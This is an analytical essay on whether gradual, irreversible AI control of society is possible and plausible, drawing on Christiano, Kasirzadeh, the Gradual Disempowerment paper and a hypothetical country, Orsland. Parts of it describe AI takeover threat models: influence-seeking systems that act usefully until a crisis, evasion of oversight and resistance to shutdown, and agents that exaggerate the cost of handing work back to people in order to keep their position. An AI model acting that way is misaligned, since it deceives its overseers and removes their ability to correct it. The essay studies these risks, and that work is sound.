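# Gradual, irreversible AI control of society: judging whether it is possible and whether it is plausible

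## The claim that people could lose control to AI little by little

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them. Some researchers argue that this loss could become irreversible without any AI system attacking anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people might live comfortably in their billions and still have permanently lost any real say in where their civilisation is going. The name comes from a January 2025 paper, but the worry is several years older and for most of that time circulated mainly among people who work on AI safety. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a general audience in October 2026.

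### The sudden takeover

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a faster loss of control, in which a company builds a machine far more capable than any person, the machine pursues a goal its makers never intended, and it takes control before anyone can stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh says these stories usually rest on two of Nick Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with quite different final goals would still find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills the people who might deactivate it and turns their bodies into paperclips.

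Recent versions have more realistic detail. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) outlines the "AI 2027" scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI to write code and uses it to develop better AI faster, until the process ends in human extinction. KPBS (2025) reported a similar warning from Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and says little time remains to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

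The problem in all these scenarios is misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what the people it affects want. Institutions can be misaligned too, for example when a police force pursues good statistics while crime continues, which happened long before computers. The gradual scenario requires misalignment in both AI systems and institutions, but depends more on the institutional kind.

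A gradual loss of control also requires less capable technology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios explains that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these are abilities a machine would need to work against its overseers. In a gradual loss of control, the overseers give the machine access themselves because it does the job well and costs little, and nobody tries to shut it down. Any reassurance from the report's view therefore applies much more to a sudden loss of control than to a gradual one.

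The endpoint of the slow route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Many writers leave price out of the definition. Kasirzadeh, for example, uses the term for capabilities comparable to human intelligence. Price matters here because a firm that could use software for its accounting replaces its accountants when the software costs less than they do. Replacement can start long before AGI, in whichever jobs AI can first do more cheaply than people.

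### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, posted *What failure looks like* on an online forum on 17 March 2019. He thought the picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong, and he described a two-part alternative.

Part I is about measurement. Machine learning works best on goals with quick, countable results, because a system can try thousands of strategies and keep the ones that score well. In Christiano's example, getting a voter named Bob to vote for Alice is such a goal, but helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for her is not, because there is no quick way to measure success. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than crime prevention, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than actual control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can count, and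 Christiano expected machine learning to push them much further in that direction. Police would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was having an effect on the world.

People would notice some of this and fix it for a while. But the fixes would grow too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people would hand them to machines too, and those machines would again pursue something easy to measure. Christiano, who called this ending a whimper, doubted there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and a state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

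In Part II, the "bang", Christiano added that training may unintentionally produce systems that seek influence, because it rewards whatever performs well and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well. Such systems would behave usefully as long as doing so served that goal. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems would fail together and people would not be able to recover. He also sketched a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

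The two parts can be judged separately. Someone who doubts that training produces power-seeking machines can still find Part I convincing, because it assumes only stronger optimisation and institutions that rely on poor measures. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe will necessarily be very unlikely. The same caution applies to every scenario that follows, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely.

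Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions come from many different AI systems, each affecting a different part of the economy, politics or the military, and they amplify one another as they spread. She compares the build-up to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

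That amplification is positive feedback, a response to a change that strengthens it. Negative feedback grows with a change but works against it, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room has warmed up. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples of positive feedback, governments watch citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments answer the resistance with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Her argument depends on such loops getting stronger while society's ability to correct itself declines, though she allows for partial recoveries along the way.

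She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that people no longer trust fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

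The numbers are stipulated for the story and are not forecasts. The word "unrecoverable" is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without any collapse being final for humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since most of the economies it disrupted were growing again within a year or two. Her scenario also ends in blackouts and war, which everyone would notice, whereas Christiano's "whimper" could end in a country where basic services still work.

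Six researchers named the idea in a paper released in January 2025. A version appeared that July at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people exercise some explicit control, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human participation. In their view, both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking, while AI also makes systems that already serve people badly more effective at whatever they pursue. The damage spreads between domains, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. They conclude that even incremental improvements in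 AI could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. On this account, building AI systems that faithfully do what their operators ask would not be enough, a point that David Duvenaud, one of the six, stressed in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025.

### An imagined country

All this is rather abstract, so picture a country called Orsland, a rich democracy of nine million people.

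In year 1, the understaffed tax office lets AI agents audit tax returns. They catch more fraud than the human auditors did, at a tenth of the cost, and other ministries copy the idea. By year 5, companies that leave purchasing and pricing to AI are undercutting those that don't, and the banks, insurers and ports have all switched. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the revenue from taxing them. A few dozen highly automated companies now provide most of the state's revenue. The government uses some of it to send every citizen a monthly payment, and most Orslanders have more money than before.

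By year 9, AI systems produce most of what people in Orsland read and watch. When people ask one of these systems whether the country should bring back human officials, it answers, politely and correctly, that this would cost more and lead to more mistakes. In year 12 the dockworkers strike, but the port keeps running without them, and they give up after nine days.

In year 14 a new party wins the election on a promise to put people back in charge of benefits and the budget. Its minister discovers that nobody left in the ministry understands how the benefits system works. The agents that run it estimate that handing it back to people would cause eleven months of missed payments, and the largest taxpayers say they could move abroad. The minister orders a review, which the agents write. By year 20 Orsland still holds elections and its courts still sit, but turnout has dropped to a third. Election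 results now have little effect on the budget, and nobody can say exactly when that changed.

No one in Orsland makes a stupid decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this general pattern, in which each decision to delegate may be reasonable while the decisions together weaken the institutions people could use to challenge or reverse them. The paper also points out that people routinely delegate and keep the power to change the rules, so the tax office in year 1 has not disempowered anybody. If there is a point at which people lose control, Orsland reaches it somewhere between the first audit and the minister's review.

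The story is also suspiciously free of setbacks. Nobody sues the ministry, no newspaper makes a scandal of the lost expertise, and no neighbouring country does better by keeping its officials. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the 2025 paper contain only positive feedback.

### AI in late 2026

Orsland's first years are now easy to imagine. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon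 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are doing less well at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

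OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users and announces agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, which is roughly what Orsland's tax office wanted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, offers some evidence about what people hand over in private life. It found that some users treated the assistant as an authority figure, and that others took complete scripts for personal decisions and appeared to follow them word for word. In the feedback data, conversations that could disempower the user became more common over time, but the researchers could not determine why. The study measures effects on individuals, though, and people who rely on AI for personal decisions can still vote a government out.

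None of this settles how likely the later years of the story are, and informed people disagree widely about that. People usually express such views as credences, the probabilities they give to claims based on the evidence they have. In the 2025 interview, Duvenaud gave a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, a broader outcome than gradual disempowerment alone. Another of the six authors wrote in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction, whether fast or slow, could be more likely than not. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. Credences show how sure people are, but readers who start from a different view also need the reasons. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a gradual loss of control over our own civilisation "might sound implausible".

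## What makes a scenario possible and what makes it plausible

People who call gradual disempowerment implausible may mean that it could not happen, or that it could happen but nobody should expect it. Describing one workable route is enough to answer the first objection but not the second, because someone can accept that the route exists and still expect voters, courts or competitors to block it.

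### Grades of possibility

"Possible" is also ambiguous. A physicist, an engineer and a constitutional lawyer who call the same proposal possible may be making different claims.

| Grade | What it requires | Example | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | The description contains no contradiction | A spaceship that outruns light | A consistent description of a world where it happens |
| Physical | The laws of nature allow it | A machine that reasons as well as a person on 20 watts of power | A case in nature, or a calculation from known laws |
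| Technical | People can build it with methods they have or can foresee | A supersonic airliner | A working prototype |
| Institutional | Real organisations, with their laws, budgets and rivals, could take every step | A country that moves all its traffic to the other side of the road overnight | A precedent, or a series of decisions that each body has the power and some reason to take |
| Possible for all we know | Nothing that people know excludes it | Before 1994, a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem | A search of current knowledge that finds no refutation |

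A scenario is logically possible if it doesn't contradict itself. This rules out a permanent loss of control that voters reverse in 2060, but few other scenarios that anyone would propose. The best proof that something is physically possible is an existing example. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so no law of nature forbids general intelligence on that much power, even if engineers never manage to build it.

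It is easy to underestimate the gap between what is technically possible and what is institutionally possible. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered a supersonic service since, although engineers know how to build the aircraft. Institutions can also do things that seem impossible. About 83% of Swedish voters rejected driving on the right in a 1955 referendum, but the government moved the whole country's traffic to the right on 3 September 1967.

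Anything institutionally possible is also technically, physically and logically possible. "Possible for all we know" describes the state of people's knowledge, so a scenario can be possible in this sense and impossible in all the others. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For more than 350 years, a mathematician could truthfully say that a counterexample might exist. Andrew Wiles's proof then showed that a counterexample had always been logically impossible.

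Gradual disempowerment would happen through ministries, firms and courts, so it has to be institutionally possible. An argument that AI could keep an institution's goals fixed indefinitely is mainly about what physics and technology allow, and doesn't settle whether any real state would get that far.

The story of Orsland is a rough attempt at the institutional kind of proof. At each step, somebody has the authority to delegate and a reason to do so. The story's lack of setbacks makes it suspicious as a forecast, but this matters much less for showing possibility, because an unlikely sequence of events can still happen. Showing that the outcome is impossible is harder, since it requires ruling out every path to it, not only this one.

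That advantage disappears when the question is how likely the outcome is. The chance that at least one of several paths happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A thousand paths with a chance of one in ten million each give at most one in ten thousand, while a single path might have a chance of 30%. The number of paths also depends on how finely the writer divides them. If Orsland's train drivers strike instead of its dockworkers, the story has a second path, but the country is in no more danger. A longer list of paths is evidence of likelihood only if somebody also gives a reason to think that each path adds appreciably to the total probability.

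### What "plausible" adds

The word "plausible" once meant "deserving applause", and it still often describes how well an audience receives a story. Audience approval is a poor test for a forecast, and several fields have tried to replace it with a more rigorous one.

Practitioners of futures studies build scenarios for governments and companies. In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, Van der Helm (2006) complained that they often used the three words interchangeably, and thought that separating them would help practitioners clarify what an exercise is for. The point is fair, since a workshop meant to stretch managers' imaginations needs only possible futures, whereas an engineer deciding the height of a sea wall needs probabilities.

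In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek, Keeler and colleagues observed that the usual quality tests for knowledge of the past and present do not carry over to scenarios. They proposed that a scenario is sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". This definition shifts attention from how a story feels to what supports it, but does not specify how much evidence is enough. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin traced the history of both terms and criticised the habit of treating them as an either/or choice, which had helped divide scenario planners into rival schools. They wanted planners to have more ways to combine the two.

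Climate researchers have taken the idea further in practice. CLICCS, a research cluster based at the University of Hamburg, publishes assessments of which climate futures are plausible. In the first, *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021*, Stammer, Engels and colleagues (2021) set out to separate plausible futures from merely possible ones. They asked whether the world would plausibly reach deep decarbonisation, meaning net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, by 2050. Known technical and economic options would in principle get the world there in time, so the answer depends on what societies do, as it does for gradual disempowerment.

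The procedure begins with a fixed outcome and a date. The researchers then write down a model of how society would have to change to get there, so that others can see what they are assuming. From that model they draw ten "social drivers", which are processes that can push towards the outcome or away from it:

- UN climate governance
- transnational initiatives
- climate-related regulation
- protests and social movements
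- litigation
- corporate responses
- fossil-fuel divestment
- consumption patterns
- journalism
- knowledge production

They ask the same questions about each driver. In CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2023* (2023), they ask whether the driver would help or hinder the scenario if it stayed on its current course, and whether present conditions favour the driver. They also ask whether there are signs that its direction is changing, what could change it, and whether it produces anything that people elsewhere can use, such as a court ruling that later plaintiffs can cite. Finally, they combine their findings on all ten drivers into one judgement.

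In 2021, CLICCS found that six drivers supported decarbonisation, but too weakly to achieve deep decarbonisation by 2050. Corporate responses and consumption patterns worked against it, and the researchers could not determine whether protests and journalism helped or hindered it. They concluded that deep decarbonisation by 2050 was not plausible without a radical boost to the drivers, though Stammer and colleagues added that it was "not impossible". CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024* reached the same verdict on plausibility, although divestment had switched since 2023 from supporting decarbonisation to inhibiting deep decarbonisation.

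The method usefully makes the assessor consider pressures in both directions and name the developments that would change the answer. But it has no rule for combining the drivers, so a reader cannot work out why six weakly supportive drivers fall short, or whether eight would have been enough. The verdict is also hard to score, because if emissions did reach net zero in 2049, the researchers could correctly say that they had never called it impossible.

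Writing on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, uses "plausible" in yet another sense. The philosopher David Resnik holds that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the kinds of scientific argument he accepts as support for a threat, including coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. Resnik stresses that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable, so people can accept a threat as plausible while thinking it will almost certainly never happen.

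So a risk assessor using Resnik's test could call gradual disempowerment plausible while a climate-style assessor called it not plausible, even if they agreed on every fact.

### Why some authors keep probability out

The Hamburg research group CLICCS calls a future plausible if its researchers expect it to unfold "with appreciable probability". Yet Stammer and colleagues consider the social side of climate futures too complex for a probabilistic description. They point out that forecasters have had some success with elections and financial markets, but that these are small parts of a society, and society as a whole has no centre from which anyone could steer it. They cite the fall of the Berlin Wall as an unforeseen event that ended an existing trend.

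CLICCS later explained the position in terms of deep uncertainty. Better data or methods can reduce some kinds of uncertainty. On this view, they cannot remove uncertainty about social events, because what people do is contingent, and this uncertainty cannot be quantified objectively.

A second reason is that forecasters may not think of every outcome. The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1, so a forecaster needs a complete list, and a list of futures decades ahead is bound to have gaps. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed instead that a person rate each outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened. Several rival futures can all rate zero surprise, and adding another doesn't change the other ratings. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*,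 argues that Shackle's theory supports scenario planners who prefer plausibility to probability.

These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. A credence is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. It can be a range, and it can leave some probability for outcomes that are not on the list. Shackle's scale also has a practical drawback. A government that finds ten futures equally unsurprising still has to decide which to spend money on, and in doing so it treats some as more pressing than others.

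A checkable definition of plausibility therefore needs to include a probability. A possible outcome is plausible if the path to it still has a non-negligible probability over a stated period, after allowing for how people, firms and states are likely to respond. The period matters because small risks add up. An event with a constant 0.1% chance each year has about a 2.5% chance of happening within 25 years and about a 63% chance within 1,000. People who disagree about whether such an event is plausible may just have different periods in mind.

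The threshold matters because what counts as "negligible" depends on what is at stake. The Dutch designed the sea defences of their most populous provinces for a storm surge with a chance of one in 10,000 per year. A garden shed isn't built to that standard because much less is at stake. For a permanent loss of control, one reader might reasonably set the threshold at 1% by 2100 and another at 5%. Either is workable as long as they choose it before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a threshold that gives the answer they already favour. Models that multiply or add up chances can then help estimate whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

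### Common errors

Writers often go from "we can't rule it out" to "it is likely" within a paragraph or two. But being unable to rule out an outcome reflects a lack of knowledge, and we usually can't rule out the opposite outcome either. For example, nobody can rule out that AI will leave people with less say over their governments, or that it will give them more. It is also a mistake to treat two possibilities as equally probable just because there are two of them. Orsland's citizens will either lose control by year 20 or they won't, but that is no reason to put the probability at 50%.

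The reverse mistake is to treat an unfamiliar scenario as impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling described a version of it in his 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, where he said that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable and so never seriously consider dangers that look strange. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. It fell that November. His mistake should worry both people who dismiss AI control because it is unfamiliar and people who are sure it would be irreversible, since the system he defended looked permanent and was not.

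A change also shouldn't be dismissed just because nobody is planning it. Stammer and colleagues observe that some deep transformations have come about through accumulated side effects or slow cultural change. For example, carbon-intensive lifestyles spread gradually around the world before their growth became exponential in the second half of the twentieth century.

The error that matters most for scenarios is to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a set of experiments on it in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*. The rule they tested is simple. For any two events A and B,

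P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

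Their experiment with forecasters is closer to the present subject. The 115 participants were attending a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, and most were professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was also higher when the forecast included a dramatic rise in oil prices, at 0.36% compared with 0.22% for the fall alone.

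The extra event, an invasion, supplies a cause for the break in relations and so makes it much easier to picture. People seem to judge the probability of an event partly by how easily they can picture it.

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later objected that many participants had probably understood "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in the sense of a coherent story. If so, their answer about Linda is sensible. The objection is weaker against the Istanbul results, because participants there gave numerical probabilities. However, no forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves.

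The wording of the question makes a difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Asking for counts can also help with scenarios. Out of 100 countries like Orsland in year 1, in how many do people lose control by year 20, and in how many do they lose it by then after a failed dock strike and a review that AI agents wrote? The second number cannot be larger than the first, even if the strike makes the story more convincing.

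It would be just as wrong to reject the general claim because a particular story is improbable. Christiano remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe will be very unlikely, and the same is true of any precise vision of a good outcome. Judging plausibility requires estimating the probability of the outcome itself, taking into account all the ways it could come about and all the ways people could stop it.

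### Precaution on possibility alone

Some people argue that if a loss would be permanent and affect everyone, its mere possibility is reason enough to act, without an estimate of how likely it is. They can appeal to the precautionary principle, but its well-known formulation in the Rio Declaration, adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, is weaker than their argument needs. Under that formulation, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This allows action when the evidence for a threat is incomplete, whereas their argument would require action even if there were no evidence beyond the mere possibility.

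The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stricter rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin gives silly results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

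- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The options they reject could end in something unacceptable.
- The threats are realistic.

Two of these conditions are a problem for anyone who wants to act on possibility alone. The last requires a credible threat, so even a defender of worst-case reasoning asks for more than possibility. The second is open to dispute because many people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI, in medicine for example.

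The standard objection to taking precautions against a merely possible harm is that the same reasoning would justify precautions against anything. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. He has pointed out that every action carries some possible risk, including regulation. A rule against all possible harm would forbid a government from using AI in its ministries and also from keeping AI out, because human officials working without it might miss a fraud that bankrupts the state.

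Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a version hardly anyone holds. Most formulations cover only severe dangers, they say, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply, but it means that the case for precaution can't rest on possibility alone, because finding the risks unequal requires comparing how bad each one is and how well the evidence supports it.

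An example from Sven Ove Hansson, also in the encyclopedia, illustrates the difficulty. A lake seems to be dying, and people can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and some think it will die either way. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the iron's side effects on animals. The worst case is −17 with the iron and −12 without it, so maximin favors doing nothing. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse off people could be than if they had chosen the other option. That difference is at most 5 with the iron and 7 without it, so this rule favors adding the iron.

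The two rules disagree, even though both are precautionary and use the same list of possibilities. Probabilities can settle the disagreement. On Hansson's values, adding the iron is better by 7 than not adding it if it saves the lake and worse by 5 otherwise, so it is worth adding on average if the chance that it saves the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves impossibility results for two formulations of the principle as a decision rule. The results show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Everyone makes such trade-offs in practice, since a state that put every reduction in catastrophic risk ahead of every ordinary good would have no money left for goods such as schools.

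Possibility alone comes closest to justifying a precaution when the precaution is cheap, easy to undo and useful for other reasons. If a measure costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L, which can be very small. This reasoning needs a limit, because a large enough L would justify a defence against any invented disaster. One sensible limit is to ask whether the evidence favours the threat over the opposite threat. Gradual disempowerment has specific mechanisms behind it, such as competition that rewards delegation and officials who lose the skills to take work back. An invented disaster has no comparable mechanisms behind it, and its opposite is usually just as easy to invent.

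Orsland could have kept 200 officials practised in paying benefits by hand. They would have been useful in any long computer failure, whether or not the country was ever at risk of losing control, and the government could have dropped the scheme in any later budget. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommend precautions of this kind, which they call "dual purpose". A ban on AI in the tax office, by contrast, would have cost Orsland the extra fraud recoveries from the first year. To justify the ban, a minister would need evidence that the danger was plausible.

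## Stating the outcome precisely enough to judge it

Before looking for that evidence, the minister would have to define the outcome. "AI has gradually and irreversibly taken control of society" could mean that one ministry can no longer pay benefits without its software, which may well happen somewhere within ten years. It could also mean that no human being will ever again influence anything important. One person could call the first likely and another could call the second far-fetched without the two disagreeing.

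Researchers have not agreed on one meaning of gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

### How gradual is "gradual"?

"Gradual" suggests slowness, but some writers use it for a fast process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He sees a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that people will gradually hand the planet over to AGI and die out as a result. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. A country that votes every four years would hold two or three elections during a ten-year handover, compared with about twenty during an 80-year one.

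The number of steps identifies the scenario better than their speed does. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no power grab, because companies, states and individuals have their own reasons to use more AI. One test is whether cancelling any single decision would have prevented the outcome. Cancelling a coup would prevent a takeover by coup, but if Orsland's tax office had turned down its AI agents in year 1, another ministry would probably have tried them in year 2. A forecast still has to state the speed, because it determines how many chances people get to correct course.

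### What control is, and who could hold it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. According to the paper, people need four things for this. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the organisation they work through must also have goals that fit theirs.

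In year 14, Orsland's new government can still set goals, and it has just won an election on one. But its information comes from a review written by the agents it wants to replace, and nobody in the ministry knows how to run the benefits system. The government therefore lacks reliable sensing and enough capacity, and would even if the agents had no goals of their own.

Control also exists at different levels, such as control over the quality of a service and control over who provides it. Chin and colleagues discuss Klarna, a payments company that replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for the human staff. Service in unusual cases then got much worse, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised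 to rehire people. Klarna had temporarily lost control of its service quality, but it could still change who did the work. Orsland has the opposite problem, because its service is excellent but its government cannot change who provides it.

The worry is that humanity could lose its capacity to change course together. People have sometimes used this capacity, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It has always been partial, since humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals. Some critics argue that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it, but a partial capacity can still be lost.

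If people lose control, it doesn't follow that AI systems gain it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions three routes to disempowerment, and each leaves control in different hands. The minister's review in Orsland, with its estimate of eleven months of missed payments, could fit any of them:

- **AI systems with aims of their own.** The agents exaggerate the disruption because they would lose their position.
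- **A few people who command AI.** The owners of the largest companies have the agents exaggerate it.
- **Institutions that nobody steers.** The estimate is accurate. Everyone involved might prefer another arrangement, but nobody can bring it about alone.

All three cases look the same to the public. An independent check of the estimate would help to tell them apart, which matters because they need different remedies. Better training of AI systems might fix the first but would not fix the second, because those agents already do what their owners want. The ministry would have to rebuild its own skills to fix the third. The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that gradual disempowerment reduces to other risks, in which case the third would matter little on its own.

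Whether humanity as a whole has lost influence also depends on who holds power. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. A dictator with an army of robots would not disenfranchise humanity, because one human would still have that influence. But he would dominate everyone else, which Bales treats as a separate kind of disempowerment. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether most people lose influence or everyone does.

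Control may also pass from one holder to another. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The owners of AI companies could likewise lose power to faster rivals and end up with no more say than anyone else.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

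People's share of economic influence can shrink even as they keep their wealth or grow richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, mostly by building and running AI systems, while consumer spending doubles. People would be better off than ever, able to buy twice as much as before, but consumer spending would have fallen to about 14% of the economy.

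Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to culture and the state. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, AI systems produce a culture that people can neither understand nor benefit from. For the state, relative disempowerment might mean less crime and better services, but elections that decide less and less. In the absolute case, the state treats people as a security risk and removes them from its decisions.

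A falling share of spending is only a rough measure of lost influence. Voters who account for 14% of spending can still have influence by passing a tax law, as long as the state enforces it. The share matters more directly for things in fixed supply, such as land. If AI companies bid for the same land as people do, people who have become twice as rich gain little when the companies have become thirty times as rich. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute even if nobody's income falls.

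### Three definitions of lock-in

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. In his definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". That is close to the everyday meaning, but it doesn't specify who would find change almost impossible. For example, a dictator may easily be able to change a regime that his subjects cannot.

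In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition because it is hard to say what options somebody has, especially an AI system that people built to dislike certain changes. They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They judge uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, rather than from ours.

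Suppose such an observer has watched a thousand countries like Orsland. In year 1, she expects people to be setting the budget a century later in 600 of them. After the minister's review, she expects this in only 20 of the countries that reached that point. On this definition, something important locked in between year 1 and the review, even if no law changed and nobody noticed.

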